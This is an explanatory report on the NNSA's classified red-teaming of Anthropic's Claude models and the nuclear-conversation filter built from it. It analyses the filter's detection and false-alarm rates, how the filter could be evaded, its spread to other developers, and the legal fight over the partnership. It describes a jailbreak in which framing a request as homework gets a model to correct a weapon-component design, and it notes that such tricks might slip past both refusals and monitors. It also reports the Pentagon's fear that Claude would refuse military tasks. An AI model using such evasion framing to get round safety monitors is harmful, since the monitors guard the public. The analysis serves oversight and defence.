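Developers save many versions of a model, called snapshots, while they train it, and an outside tester often receives one before the final version exists. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 when Anthropic released the model on 9 November. METR had made its observations by 23 September, almost seven weeks earlier, on a snapshot it elsewhere called "Model 3 Early". The assessment dealt with AI research, not nuclear weapons, but a classified test could also be run on a snapshot older than the released model.

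The difference between the snapshot tested and the model released may be small, and developers can check. Anthropic's outside experts red-teamed an earlier snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 because red-teaming takes a long time. Anthropic then compared automated test scores and concluded that the snapshot and the released model had similar dangerous abilities. But it also found that some snapshots were stronger on weapons and others on cyberattacks or working independently, so it counts the highest score that any snapshot achieves. The NNSA could do the same, but would need to bring several snapshots into the facility.

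Testing would also have to be quick. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. A 30-day evaluation that began on the first date would have ended nine days after the second. To red-team every new model before release, the NNSA would need a snapshot well in advance, and the model would then be more likely to change after the test. One sensible compromise is to have experts red-team an early snapshot and then run the automated tests on the final version. If its scores differ much from the snapshot's, the experts can red-team the final version too.

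The final weights are only part of what people use. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is available to everyone, while Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos. A test of the weights alone would give the same result for both, even if one refused a dangerous request that the other answered.

Many people use AI models that can search the web, but a top secret network has to be kept apart from the public internet. A model tested inside the facility may therefore seem less capable than the public version, unless the testers give it a large collection of documents to search. In its own tests of weapons knowledge, Anthropic gives its models search and research tools to avoid underestimating what they can do.

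### What the company hears back

After the test, officials have to decide what they can tell the company. Anthropic says the NNSA "shares only high-level metrics and guidance", to protect sensitive nuclear information. How useful this is depends on what the metrics and guidance include. Suppose a tester finds that the model will correct an error in the design of a weapon component if the user says it is a homework problem. Officials could report this in several ways.

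| What officials send | What the company could do | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | Reproduce the problem and train the model not to repeat it | The technical detail, and that officials take it seriously |
| "The model helps with weapon components if the user mentions homework" | Write its own examples of the trick and train on those | Little, if the type of component is left out |
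| "The model gave concerning help in 12 of 200 tests" | Find out whether the next version does better | Very little |
| "The safeguards need more work" | Strengthen them all, or delay the release | Almost nothing |

The second kind of message is often the best compromise, because it describes how the tester got the answer without including the answer. The homework trick is not a nuclear secret, and Anthropic's engineers would know how to look for it. This works less well if the model has said too much about one technical detail, because officials may be unable to describe the problem without identifying that detail.

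Scores are easier to release but harder to interpret. Twelve concerning answers in 200 may be alarming if the questions resembled those of ordinary users, but reassuring if they were the cleverest attacks a team of weapons designers could think of. Scores are more useful for comparing models. If the next version gives concerning help in 40 of the same 200 tests, the company knows something has gone wrong, even though it cannot see the questions.

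A model can also get a perfect score by chance. If it gives a dangerous answer to 1% of a certain kind of question, it has about a 5% chance of answering 300 such questions without giving one, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.05. A company that hears only that the NNSA "found no dangerous answers" cannot tell whether the testers asked 30 questions or 30,000. In most cases, officials could safely disclose the number of questions and whether they tested a modified version of the model.

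NSM-25 also directed agencies to share their results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days of finishing a test, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The institute was to be the main channel for telling a developer that its model could seriously harm public safety. This gave companies one office to deal with but could also add a step between the weapons expert who found a problem and the engineer who had to fix it. Anthropic and the NNSA worked together directly. The NNSA eventually drew on the red-teaming to write its list of risk indicators, which was much more useful than a score.

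### A cloud for nuclear secrets

The NNSA now has a computing system that might make such tests easier. On 30 June 2026, it announced a cloud for Secret/Restricted Data, set up with AWS (NNSA, 2026). It is the first cloud environment authorized to process this kind of information across the whole organisation. Top Secret weapons data would have to stay elsewhere.

The NNSA built the cloud mainly for its own weapons work. It is meant to connect distant laboratories, factories and other sites, and to let weapons designers and producers share tools. Its uses include engineering, simulation and data analysis. It will also support the NNSA's part in the Genesis Mission, a programme launched by presidential order in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

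The NNSA does not list testing companies' AI models among the cloud's uses. If the agency did allow such testing, the cloud could help by letting experts at several laboratories question one installed copy of a model. Using the cloud would not settle who may hold the model's weights or what the company may learn from the results.

### What the public can see

Anthropic does not publish the results of the NNSA's tests, though in 2024 it told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic covers nuclear and radiological risk in one paragraph, where it also says that it runs no nuclear tests itself. The same card has more than ten pages on biological tests, with descriptions, thresholds and scores.

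Later documents contain less about this testing. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) assesses four kinds of catastrophic risk: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. Nuclear weapons are not a separate category, though the September card for Mythos 5.1 gives weapons development as an example of a field where automated research could be dangerous. That card is more than 200 pages long and has no section on nuclear tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises the company's findings on catastrophic risk under chemical and biological weapons, AI research and misalignment.

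The same pattern seems to hold for the newest Claude models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's strong safeguards as covering cybersecurity and biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a long review of the system card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, has headings for biological threats, cyber abilities and many other subjects but none for nuclear tests. The missing heading is weak evidence about the card itself, because the review concentrates on what is new.

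None of this means that the NNSA has stopped testing. It may have tested every one of these models and asked Anthropic not to discuss it, or Anthropic may have decided to focus its published reports on other risks. The tests may also have become less frequent. Outsiders have no good way to tell these possibilities apart.

Independent reviewers can examine how a company reports a test, but they cannot check a result that the company has not published. For example, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, set out to judge how transparent and verifiable the card was, and compared it with cards from OpenAI and Google.

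Readers of METR's assessment cannot repeat the work, but they are better able to judge how much to trust its conclusion. They know when METR made its observations, what kind of access it had, and that Anthropic had a chance to edit the text before METR approved it.

The government's own interests are another reason to want such details about nuclear tests. In 2025 Axios described the partnership as a search for ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments, which is different from checking whether the public version could help someone build a bomb. An agency may want both, but a model that is safe for cleared staff to use may not be safe to offer to everyone. NSM-25 treated an agency's tests of a product it might buy separately from the safety tests.

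Anthropic and the NNSA could publish a lot without revealing anything about weapons. They could name the model and snapshot, give the dates of the test, and say whether the testers removed the model's refusals and whether Anthropic changed its safeguards as a result. The NNSA could also publish an unclassified summary of its view on whether its testing methods are good enough, a view NSM-25 had required it to give the President every year.

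## Building the nuclear filter and measuring its errors

After a year of red-teaming Claude in a classified facility, the NNSA helped Anthropic build a filter to detect nuclear weapons work in ordinary conversations. Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025. In a test on invented prompts, the filter flagged 94.8% of the concerning ones and none of the benign ones. But the test was so small that the true rate of false alarms could be anywhere from zero to tens of thousands per million innocent conversations about nuclear subjects.

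### From a list to a filter

NNSA staff wrote the list of risk indicators after seeing how Claude responded to their attacks, so it probably reflects how such conversations go as well as what weapons scientists worry about. Anthropic says the staff designed it to separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published the list.

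The legal status of the NNSA's list is unclear. Anthropic says only that the agency wrote it at a classification level that let officials share it with the company's team. The list is most likely unclassified but controlled, because Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams worked from it and the resulting filter runs on the public's conversations. Anthropic's wording would also fit a classified list that only a few cleared employees handled, but the company would then have struggled to use the filter outside a secure facility.

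Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that the filter could block concerning conversations, "like those about building nuclear reactors". Both the blocking and the reactor example are doubtful, because Anthropic describes the filter as a tool for monitoring conversations and counts discussions of nuclear energy as benign. A monitoring tool may flag a student's coursework without the student ever knowing.

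A company can turn a list of indicators into a filter in two main ways. It can put the indicators into a language model's instructions and have the model label each conversation, which makes the list easy to update. Or it can train a model on many labelled examples. The trained filter is usually cheaper to run, but the company has to retrain it when the list changes. Anthropic has not said which method it chose, though Axios reported that the company used synthetic prompts to both train and test the filter.

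Anthropic refers to the filter's "scores", which suggests that the filter rates each conversation and the company chooses the score at which to flag it. Suppose a question about reactor fuel scores 20 out of 100 and a request for help with a bomb component scores 90. Any cut-off between those scores would label both correctly. A cut-off of 40 would also catch a disguised request that scored 45, but it would wrongly flag a historian's question about the Manhattan Project that scored 42. Anthropic published results for only one setting, so outsiders cannot tell how many additional concerning prompts the filter would have caught if the company had accepted a few false alarms.

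The best setting also depends on how much help the model could give. In September 2026, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at cyberattacks, accepting that the filters would block some harmless work. It could adjust the nuclear filter in the same way, but because it doesn't test its models' nuclear capabilities itself, it would depend on the NNSA to tell it whether a new model was more dangerous.

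### Testing with invented prompts

The usual way to test a filter is to have experts label a random sample of real conversations, then measure how often the filter's labels match theirs. For the nuclear filter, this would have meant sending users' private conversations to a government agency. The NNSA could have written a test containing classified information, but it could not have shared it with Anthropic.

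Anthropic says that bridging this gap was harder than any of the technical work. The two sides did it with synthetic test prompts:

1. The NNSA gave Anthropic some example prompts.
2. Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label.
3. Anthropic ran these prompts through the filter and sent the results to the NNSA.
4. The NNSA checked whether the filter's scores agreed with the expected labels.
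5. Anthropic refined the filter in response, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

No user had written any of the prompts, so the NNSA could read them all. The prompts didn't have to contain secrets, because someone can ask for dangerous help without knowing the answer. The NNSA supplied the examples and could leave out any question that would itself reveal too much.

Invented prompts, however, are only as varied as the examples and imagination used to write them. Companies usually have a language model write them, and these prompts tend to be clearer and better spelled than what people type. A real user may switch between subjects for an hour, paste in half a document or never quite say what they want.

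It is also somewhat unclear what the NNSA checked. According to Anthropic, the agency compared the filter's scores with the expected labels, whereas FedScoop reports that it confirmed whether the filter's judgements were correct. The second would be a stronger check. If Anthropic wrongly labelled a dangerous prompt as benign and the filter made the same mistake, the score would match the label, and only an expert who read the prompt would notice the error. The NNSA's experts probably read at least some of the prompts, since they gave feedback, but neither Anthropic nor FedScoop says how many experts took part or how often they disagreed.

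Repeating the cycle can also make a filter look better than it is. If a company adjusts its filter until it does well on one set of prompts, the filter's score on those prompts will be higher than it would be on new ones. Developers avoid this by setting some prompts aside for a final test. Anthropic called its results preliminary and did not say whether it had set any prompts aside.

### What the results imply

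Anthropic reported that the filter labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly, with a detection rate of 94.8% and no false positives. FedScoop reported that there were more than 300 prompts.

Axios corrected its story about these results. It had first described the remaining 5.2% as benign conversations that the filter labelled harmful, when they were harmful conversations that it labelled benign. The filter therefore missed about one concerning prompt in twenty, rather than flagging about one harmless prompt in twenty.

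Anthropic did not say how many prompts of each kind it used, but the three percentages imply that about 73% were concerning. The filter made no mistakes on benign prompts, so every error was a concerning prompt that it missed. These misses were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so the share of prompts that were concerning was 0.038 / 0.052, or about 0.73.

About 73% of the prompts must therefore have been concerning. In a set of 300, that is about 219 concerning prompts and 81 benign ones. Because the percentages are rounded, only certain whole-number counts fit them. The smallest sets of more than 300 prompts that fit would have 12 misses among about 230 concerning prompts, and 79 to 90 benign ones.

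Because of this mix, the overall accuracy, reported as "96%" in most news coverage, is a poor guide to the filter's quality. A filter that flagged every prompt would have been 73% accurate on this test. Very few conversations in real use are concerning, so a useless filter that flagged nothing would be more than 99.9% accurate there.

The detection rate is fairly well established for prompts like those in the test. With 12 misses among 230, the true rate is probably between 91% and 97%. The false-positive rate is much less certain because it rests on only about 80 benign prompts. A filter that wrongly flagged 3.7% of such prompts would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 80 of them, since 0.963<sup>80</sup> is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the test rules out a false-positive rate above about 3.7%, but not a lower one.

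Even that limit holds only if the prompts were independent, and many may have been variations on the same few NNSA examples. If the 80 benign prompts contained only 20 different ideas, the upper limit would be about 14%.

### From 80 prompts to a million conversations

Anthropic has not published real conversation counts, so this example assumes a million benign conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 concerning ones. At the detection rate from the test, the filter would catch about 95 of the 100 concerning conversations. It could also wrongly flag anywhere from none to about 37,000 of the benign ones.

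| True false-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flagged conversations that are concerning | Benign test prompts needed, with no errors, to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | About half | About 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 12 | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | About 1 in 106 | About 300 |
| 3.7% | 37,000 | About 1 in 390 | About 80 |

At the highest rate, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each flagged conversation would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to review them all. Anthropic would surely have noticed a problem that large once the filter was running, and it says the filter performed well. The true rate is therefore probably well below 3.7%, but Anthropic has not published a figure.

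These estimates apply only to conversations like the benign prompts in the test. Most people ask Claude about other things, such as recipes or code, and the filter would presumably almost never flag those. So the false-positive rate should be much lower across all of Claude's traffic than among nuclear conversations.

Even a small false-positive rate adds up for people who often discuss nuclear subjects. If a nuclear engineering student had 50 conversations with Claude in a term, a rate of 3.7% would give them an 85% chance of at least one flag. At 0.1%, the chance would be about 5%. In practice, it's likely that most students would never be flagged and a few, whose theses were close to a sensitive subject, would be flagged repeatedly.

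Anthropic could easily have narrowed this range by testing more benign prompts, which contain no secrets and which a company's own staff can write by the thousands without much help from a weapons expert. Using mostly concerning prompts made sense for measuring how many the filter would miss. But real traffic is mostly benign, and a company needs far more benign prompts to predict how often its filter will flag innocent users.

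### The filter on real conversations

Anthropic began running the filter on a percentage of Claude's traffic as what it called an experimental addition to its safeguards. It did not disclose the percentage, which matters as much as the detection rate. If the filter saw a tenth of all conversations, chosen at random, it would catch only nine or ten of every 100 concerning ones.

The filter would do better against someone who kept coming back. A person who had 20 concerning conversations would have about an 86% chance of at least one flag, assuming the filter checked a random tenth of them and its misses were also random. Partial monitoring is therefore more useful against a long weapons project than against a single dangerous question. But if the filter missed that person's conversations for the same reason each time, perhaps because they were in an unusual language, further conversations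 would add little to the chance of a flag.

Anthropic found real conversations "more complex and surprising" than its test prompts. News from the Middle East, presumably about the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, led many people to ask Claude about nuclear weapons, and the filter wrongly flagged some of their conversations. The false-positive rate in real use was therefore not zero. The test had apparently not covered conversations in which people with no interest in building a weapon use the vocabulary of weapons programmes because of the news.

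Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second step called hierarchical summarisation, which reviews many flagged conversations together. A single question about how quickly a country could enrich uranium might look suspicious, but hundreds of similar questions on the day of an air strike look like people following the news. If this step correctly dismissed 99% of false alarms, human reviewers would have 370 to check instead of 37,000.

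However, someone who wanted a weapon could be harder to spot during such a surge. A summary of 200 conversations about the news and one about weapon design might describe the whole group as current affairs. Anthropic could test for this by adding an invented weapons conversation to a group of news questions and checking whether it was still flagged after the second step. The second step also cannot recover a conversation that the filter never flagged.

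The filter also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who were doing routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know the filter was running. This is useful evidence because the filter worked in normal use on prompts from people who had not helped to build it. But Anthropic does not report how many prompts the red-teamers sent or how many the filter missed, so the episode gives no detection rate. The red-teamers were also not trying to evade the filter, and they may have known no more about nuclear weapons than other company staff. A physicist who had worked on a weapons programme might phrase the same request very differently.

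The filter's misses in real traffic are almost impossible to count. In the example above, five concerning conversations would go unflagged among a million benign ones. Reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any of the five, and without secret knowledge they might not recognise it. Planted conversations would measure misses better. The NNSA could write a few hundred at a classification level it could share, and Anthropic could mix them into the traffic without telling the people who run the filter.

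Someone also has to decide what to do about the conversations that remain flagged. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) describes an Anthropic job advertisement for an enforcement analyst specialising in radiological and nuclear harms, one of several posts for people who know a dangerous subject well and can think like an attacker. The advertisement suggests that Anthropic still expected to need human judgement on nuclear cases almost a year after the announcement.

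Anthropic has not publicly described the filter catching anyone trying to build a nuclear weapon. In September 2026 it reported that it had blocked malicious uses of its models, and PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) highlighted examples involving cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Real nuclear cases may be extremely rare, or Anthropic and the government may prefer not to disclose them.

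### Whether anyone needed the filter

Some researchers doubt that language models are capable enough to justify this kind of work. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry's power, argue that claims about AI safety often rest on unfounded assumptions about what AI systems can do. Their paper is mainly about the military use of AI and was published four months before the filter was released, but several of its arguments apply to the filter.

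They object to AI companies' version of red-teaming because testers look for harmful answers without defining the situation in which those answers would cause harm, and note that safeguards based on such tests have repeatedly proved brittle. The nuclear filter grew out of red-teaming, so it may share this weakness, and Anthropic has published no results from people trying to evade it. But NNSA staff know much more than most red-teamers about what a weapons programme needs. The filter is also separate from the model it monitors, so a trick that gets Claude to answer does not necessarily get past the filter.

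In 2024, before the filter existed, NNSA official Wendin Smith told Axios that there was "a national security imperative" in finding out whether AI could produce outputs that posed nuclear or radiological risks. Her statement gave a reason for testing but did not establish that the tests had found anything. When Anthropic announced the filter, it argued that models were becoming more capable and that it needed to watch whether they could give users dangerous technical knowledge, but it did not say that Claude already could.

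In February 2026, Anthropic gave another reason for wanting the government's help. It wrote that it had a limited understanding of who might seek the most advanced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of which AI abilities would help them, partly because access to information is restricted. The company was trying to judge whether Claude could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources. If answering that question requires secret information, both Anthropic and its critics are arguing without some of the evidence they need.

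A public chatbot may be dangerous even though it has presumably never seen a secret weapon design, because the Livermore physicists and the Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips produced their designs from the open literature. Zhang and Henderson quote Phillips describing himself as a below-average physics student. An AI model has been trained on far more of that literature than any of them had read, but that doesn't mean it can identify which parts are reliable.

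A first nuclear weapon depends on physics that scientists worked out in the 1940s, so some sceptics' objection that language models cannot produce new scientific knowledge was never very relevant to it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) said that this objection was weakening, because models had started to produce new proofs and suggest new chemical reaction mechanisms, and after another year of progress it no longer holds. The paper's most cautious scenario has AI levelling off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. Such a student has more training than Phillips had, and only a little less than the Livermore physicists had when they started.

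A stronger objection is that most people couldn't build a bomb even if they knew how. In the same paper's mathematical model, AI quickly shortens design work, but the supply of nuclear material and the laws of physics set limits that better AI cannot remove. That fits the Frontier Model Forum's view that material is the main bottleneck. A filter would therefore matter most against a government, or a group with a government's help, that already had the material or expected to get it, though they also have ways to find physicists instead of relying on AI.

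### What the models of 2026 can do

With no published nuclear tests to go on, the best public evidence comes from chemistry and biology, and it supports parts of both arguments.

Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also describes an exercise on a harmless problem, in which five biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams did slightly better on average, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible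 without the model.

That is some evidence that AI can help trained scientists work outside their own field, as the Livermore physicists had to. The comparison is indirect because the biologists only wrote a plan, had expert help with the model and were defending a crop.

The same model made mistakes that would be serious in weapons work. Reviewers of its advice on chemical and biological weapons found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that were guesses. It also overstated what its designs could do. A nuclear weapon designer who relied on numbers like these might waste years or scarce material. But someone well trained in physics could catch many of the errors and would still save time on the rest.

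Language models in late 2026 are therefore hard to dismiss as too weak for the question to matter, though they may still add little to what a competent physicist could find in a library. A monitoring filter is a reasonable precaution even so, because it costs the company little and can be running before a more dangerous model arrives. The case for blocking conversations based on the filter alone is weaker, because little is known about its false alarms.

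### Who decides what is good enough

Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that companies with an interest in selling AI are setting the standards for its safety, and that corporate secrecy combined with military classification prevents independent scrutiny. Anthropic had such an interest. Axios noted in 2024 that AI companies were competing for government contracts, and that Anthropic had just formed a partnership with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for many government agencies. A close relationship with the NNSA could help Anthropic win such contracts.

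A related concern is how much government information a private company should receive. The sharing here looks fairly modest. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic received the indicators, some example prompts, feedback on labels and general findings from the red-teaming, all at a level officials had agreed to share. The filter did not require access to raw weapons data, which would be a much bigger step. But the public has only the company's description of what it received.

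Safety engineers normally decide how much risk is acceptable before they measure a system against that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a scale engineers use to grade safety functions, such as emergency shutdown systems, by how often they fail when needed. The lowest grade covers failure rates between 1% and 10%, and the highest covers rates below 0.01%. Judged only by its 5.2% miss rate, which corresponds to reducing a risk by a factor of about 19, the nuclear filter would fall in the lowest grade.

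The comparison is rough. Emergency shutdown systems do not face opponents who choose their words to avoid triggering them, so the comparison makes the filter's figure look too favourable. But Claude also refuses many dangerous requests itself. If it refused 90% of them and the filter caught 94.8% of the rest, only about one in 200 would be answered without being noticed. That calculation assumes the two safeguards fail independently, and a request disguised as homework might well get past both.

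Whether a 5.2% miss rate is acceptable depends on what a miss could lead to, which the NNSA is better placed to judge than Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that the filter "appears to strike the right balance" between caution and permissiveness. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has said what miss rate would have been too high.

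## Extending the arrangement to other companies and keeping it in force

Anthropic's nuclear filter covers only Claude, so anyone who suspects that Claude is monitored can take the same questions to another company's chatbot. The filter would do far more good if other developers had one too. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says Anthropic will share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, in the hope that any AI developer could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Those developers would also need the government's help, because Anthropic can share only its method.

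### What another developer would need

Another developer would first need the list of risk indicators. Anthropic probably cannot share its copy, because officials decide who needs to know its contents. Most of the list should work for any chatbot, since the physics of weapons is the same. But NNSA staff wrote it after a year of attacking Claude, so it may miss the weaknesses of a different kind of model, such as one that produces engineering drawings.

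The developer would also need permission to hold the list. If the list is controlled but unclassified, as seems likely, the company would need secure storage and staff with a need to know, but the staff wouldn't need clearances. A classified version would take much longer to arrange. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company rather than a person to support classified projects, only after 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. A developer that applied in December 2026 and waited as long would get its clearance in June 2028, and would probably have replaced its models several times by then.

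Checking labels for five companies would take roughly half of one person's working year. If two experts each spend five minutes on each of 300 test prompts, one round takes 50 hours, so four rounds a year at each company would take 1,000 hours. Red-teaming each company's models in a classified facility would take much longer. Few people can do either job, and some of them have other work at the NNSA or the Energy Department's national laboratories, with which Anthropic says it developed the filter.

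Officials could save time by giving every company the same labelled prompts. If they labelled different prompts for each company, they would have to count the total number of labels given to all companies, because companies could pool their labels to work out a secret threshold.

Finally, the developer would need updates, because the list will become outdated as models improve and weapons experts' concerns change. The Frontier Model Forum could share some of these updates without the government. For example, when news from the Middle East set off Anthropic's filter, the false alarms presumably contained no secrets, so Anthropic could have warned other developers about the problem. But only the NNSA can tell developers about a dangerous subject that is missing from the list.

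### Who has adopted it

Anthropic's announcement names no other company with such a filter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta or any developer of downloadable models has since built one with the NNSA. The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 paper on nuclear security does not clarify this, because its workshops left out weapons development. A company could have adopted the filter without announcing it, since the list is restricted and the NNSA may not want publicity.

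OpenAI looks well placed to do so. In August 2024 it agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test its models for national security risks before release, Axios reported. Los Alamos, one of the NNSA's three weapons laboratories, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Some of the people best qualified to red-team those models may therefore already have access to them at work, but the laboratory runs them to speed up its own research, not to test their safety.

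### Models that anyone can download

A filter like Anthropic's works because every conversation with the public version of Claude passes through servers where Anthropic can run the filter. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the model themselves, and the developer can't see or filter their conversations.

The developer could publish a filter along with the model, but users could leave it out. Anyone who had the filter's file could also get as many labels from it as they liked, without the NNSA or the developer noticing, and so work out where the line is that officials had tried to blur.

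For such a model, the NNSA's help is most useful before release, because the developer cannot recall the copies if experts discover a problem later. NNSA experts could test the model with its refusals removed, since users can remove them too, and advise the developer whether to publish the weights. The developer could also use the indicators to keep some documents out of the training data. That would probably remove some legitimate physics as well, and a determined user could restore much of the missing material through further training. The NNSA is also unlikely to give its list to a foreign developer, whose model Americans can download just as easily.

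Anthropic has a milder version of the same problem with Claude Gov, the models it makes for national security agencies. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. Once the model is running on the government's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. This seems reasonable for cleared users doing authorised work, but the agency then has to watch for misuse by its own staff.

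### The order to stop using Claude

The partnership proved most vulnerable to politics. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute did not concern the nuclear filter.

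On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Congress created that label for cases where an adversary might sabotage military computer systems through a supplier.

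Within days, the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that it funded and that used Anthropic's AI, and it sent the company "stop-work" orders. At the time, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying only that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. The stop-work orders became public later, in the court record.

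The court's account of the orders does not name the projects they covered. Anthropic lists two past projects with the Energy Department, the nuclear filter and a rollout of Claude at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, and officials may have been thinking mainly of the rollout. But red-teaming Claude requires using it, so the order to stop using it would have covered the safety tests too. Checking labels on a list of prompts does not strictly require Claude, but an official who had just received the President's order would have had little reason to test whether it allowed such work.

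The filter probably kept running, because it is on Anthropic's servers and the President's order applied to federal agencies. But the company would have lost access to the people who could tell it what the filter was missing.

The NNSA's pause fell in the weeks when its advice on a new model would have been especially useful. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), issued on 26 March, barred the agencies from carrying out the President's order, with effect after seven days. On 7 April, five days after that delay ended, Anthropic publicly announced Mythos, a new model it considered capable enough to brief senior officials on before anyone outside the company could use it.

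### What the courts decided

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for public criticism of the government, and had given it no fair chance to respond first. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, lists eight agencies besides the Pentagon whose orders to stop using Anthropic's products were unlawful, including the Energy Department. Judge Lin excused several other agencies because they had taken only interim steps. The NNSA had spoken of a "pause", but she counted the Energy Department's action as a final order.

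Her ruling does not require anyone to work with Anthropic. An agency may still end a contract for a lawful reason, such as preferring another supplier.

A month later, Anthropic lost a parallel case in Washington, DC. An appeals court voted two to one to uphold the supply chain risk label that the Pentagon had also given the company under a different law, passed in 2018. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) describes the bar more narrowly, as covering Defense Department work. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary, whereas Judge Lin had seen no evidence that the company would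 sabotage its model.

The NNSA is part of the Energy Department, so the Washington ruling does not directly stop it from working with Anthropic, but the ruling could still hinder the collaboration. A weapons laboratory that also works for the Pentagon would presumably have to keep Claude out of its Pentagon projects, and its managers might find it simpler not to use Claude at all.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch.

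As of December 2026, the Energy Department may not use the February order as a reason to cut off Anthropic, but it has no duty to continue the nuclear work, and there is no public confirmation that the work resumed. MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026) reports that in April the government told the court it was complying. Agencies other than the Pentagon had sent copies of the injunction to their staff, but this does not show that any NNSA expert resumed testing Claude. In the summer, the government's lawyers pointed out that agencies had not terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and Judge Lin replied that her injunction was the reason. If the nuclear work depended on a contract, that contract probably survived at least until then.

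Other agencies' behaviour gives few clues. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was starting to use Mythos while the government was defending the supply chain label in court. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5 by late June because of the dispute. The NNSA may likewise have restarted only some of the work.

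### The end of the testing orders

While the lawsuits were under way, the President also removed the main public orders to test AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, rescinds NSM-25, the Biden administration memorandum that had given those orders to the Energy Department. An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

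The published text of NSPM-11 orders no tests for nuclear, chemical or biological risk. It calls for standard test methods and a test range, but these are for AI that the government itself will use. The secret cyber tests of 2026 come under a separate order, Executive Order 14409. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, due within 90 days, by 3 September. The annex could order tests for nuclear risk, and there would be good reasons to keep the details secret. But outsiders can no longer ask whether the Energy Department has met a publicly stated duty, as they could with NSM-25's deadlines.

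NSPM-11 does not forbid such tests either, and one provision might help. By early October, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies were to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI from theft. The partnerships may include joint red-teaming, shared threat intelligence and help with vetting staff. A nuclear testing programme needs all of these, so the NNSA could perhaps add the programme to a partnership it was setting up anyway.

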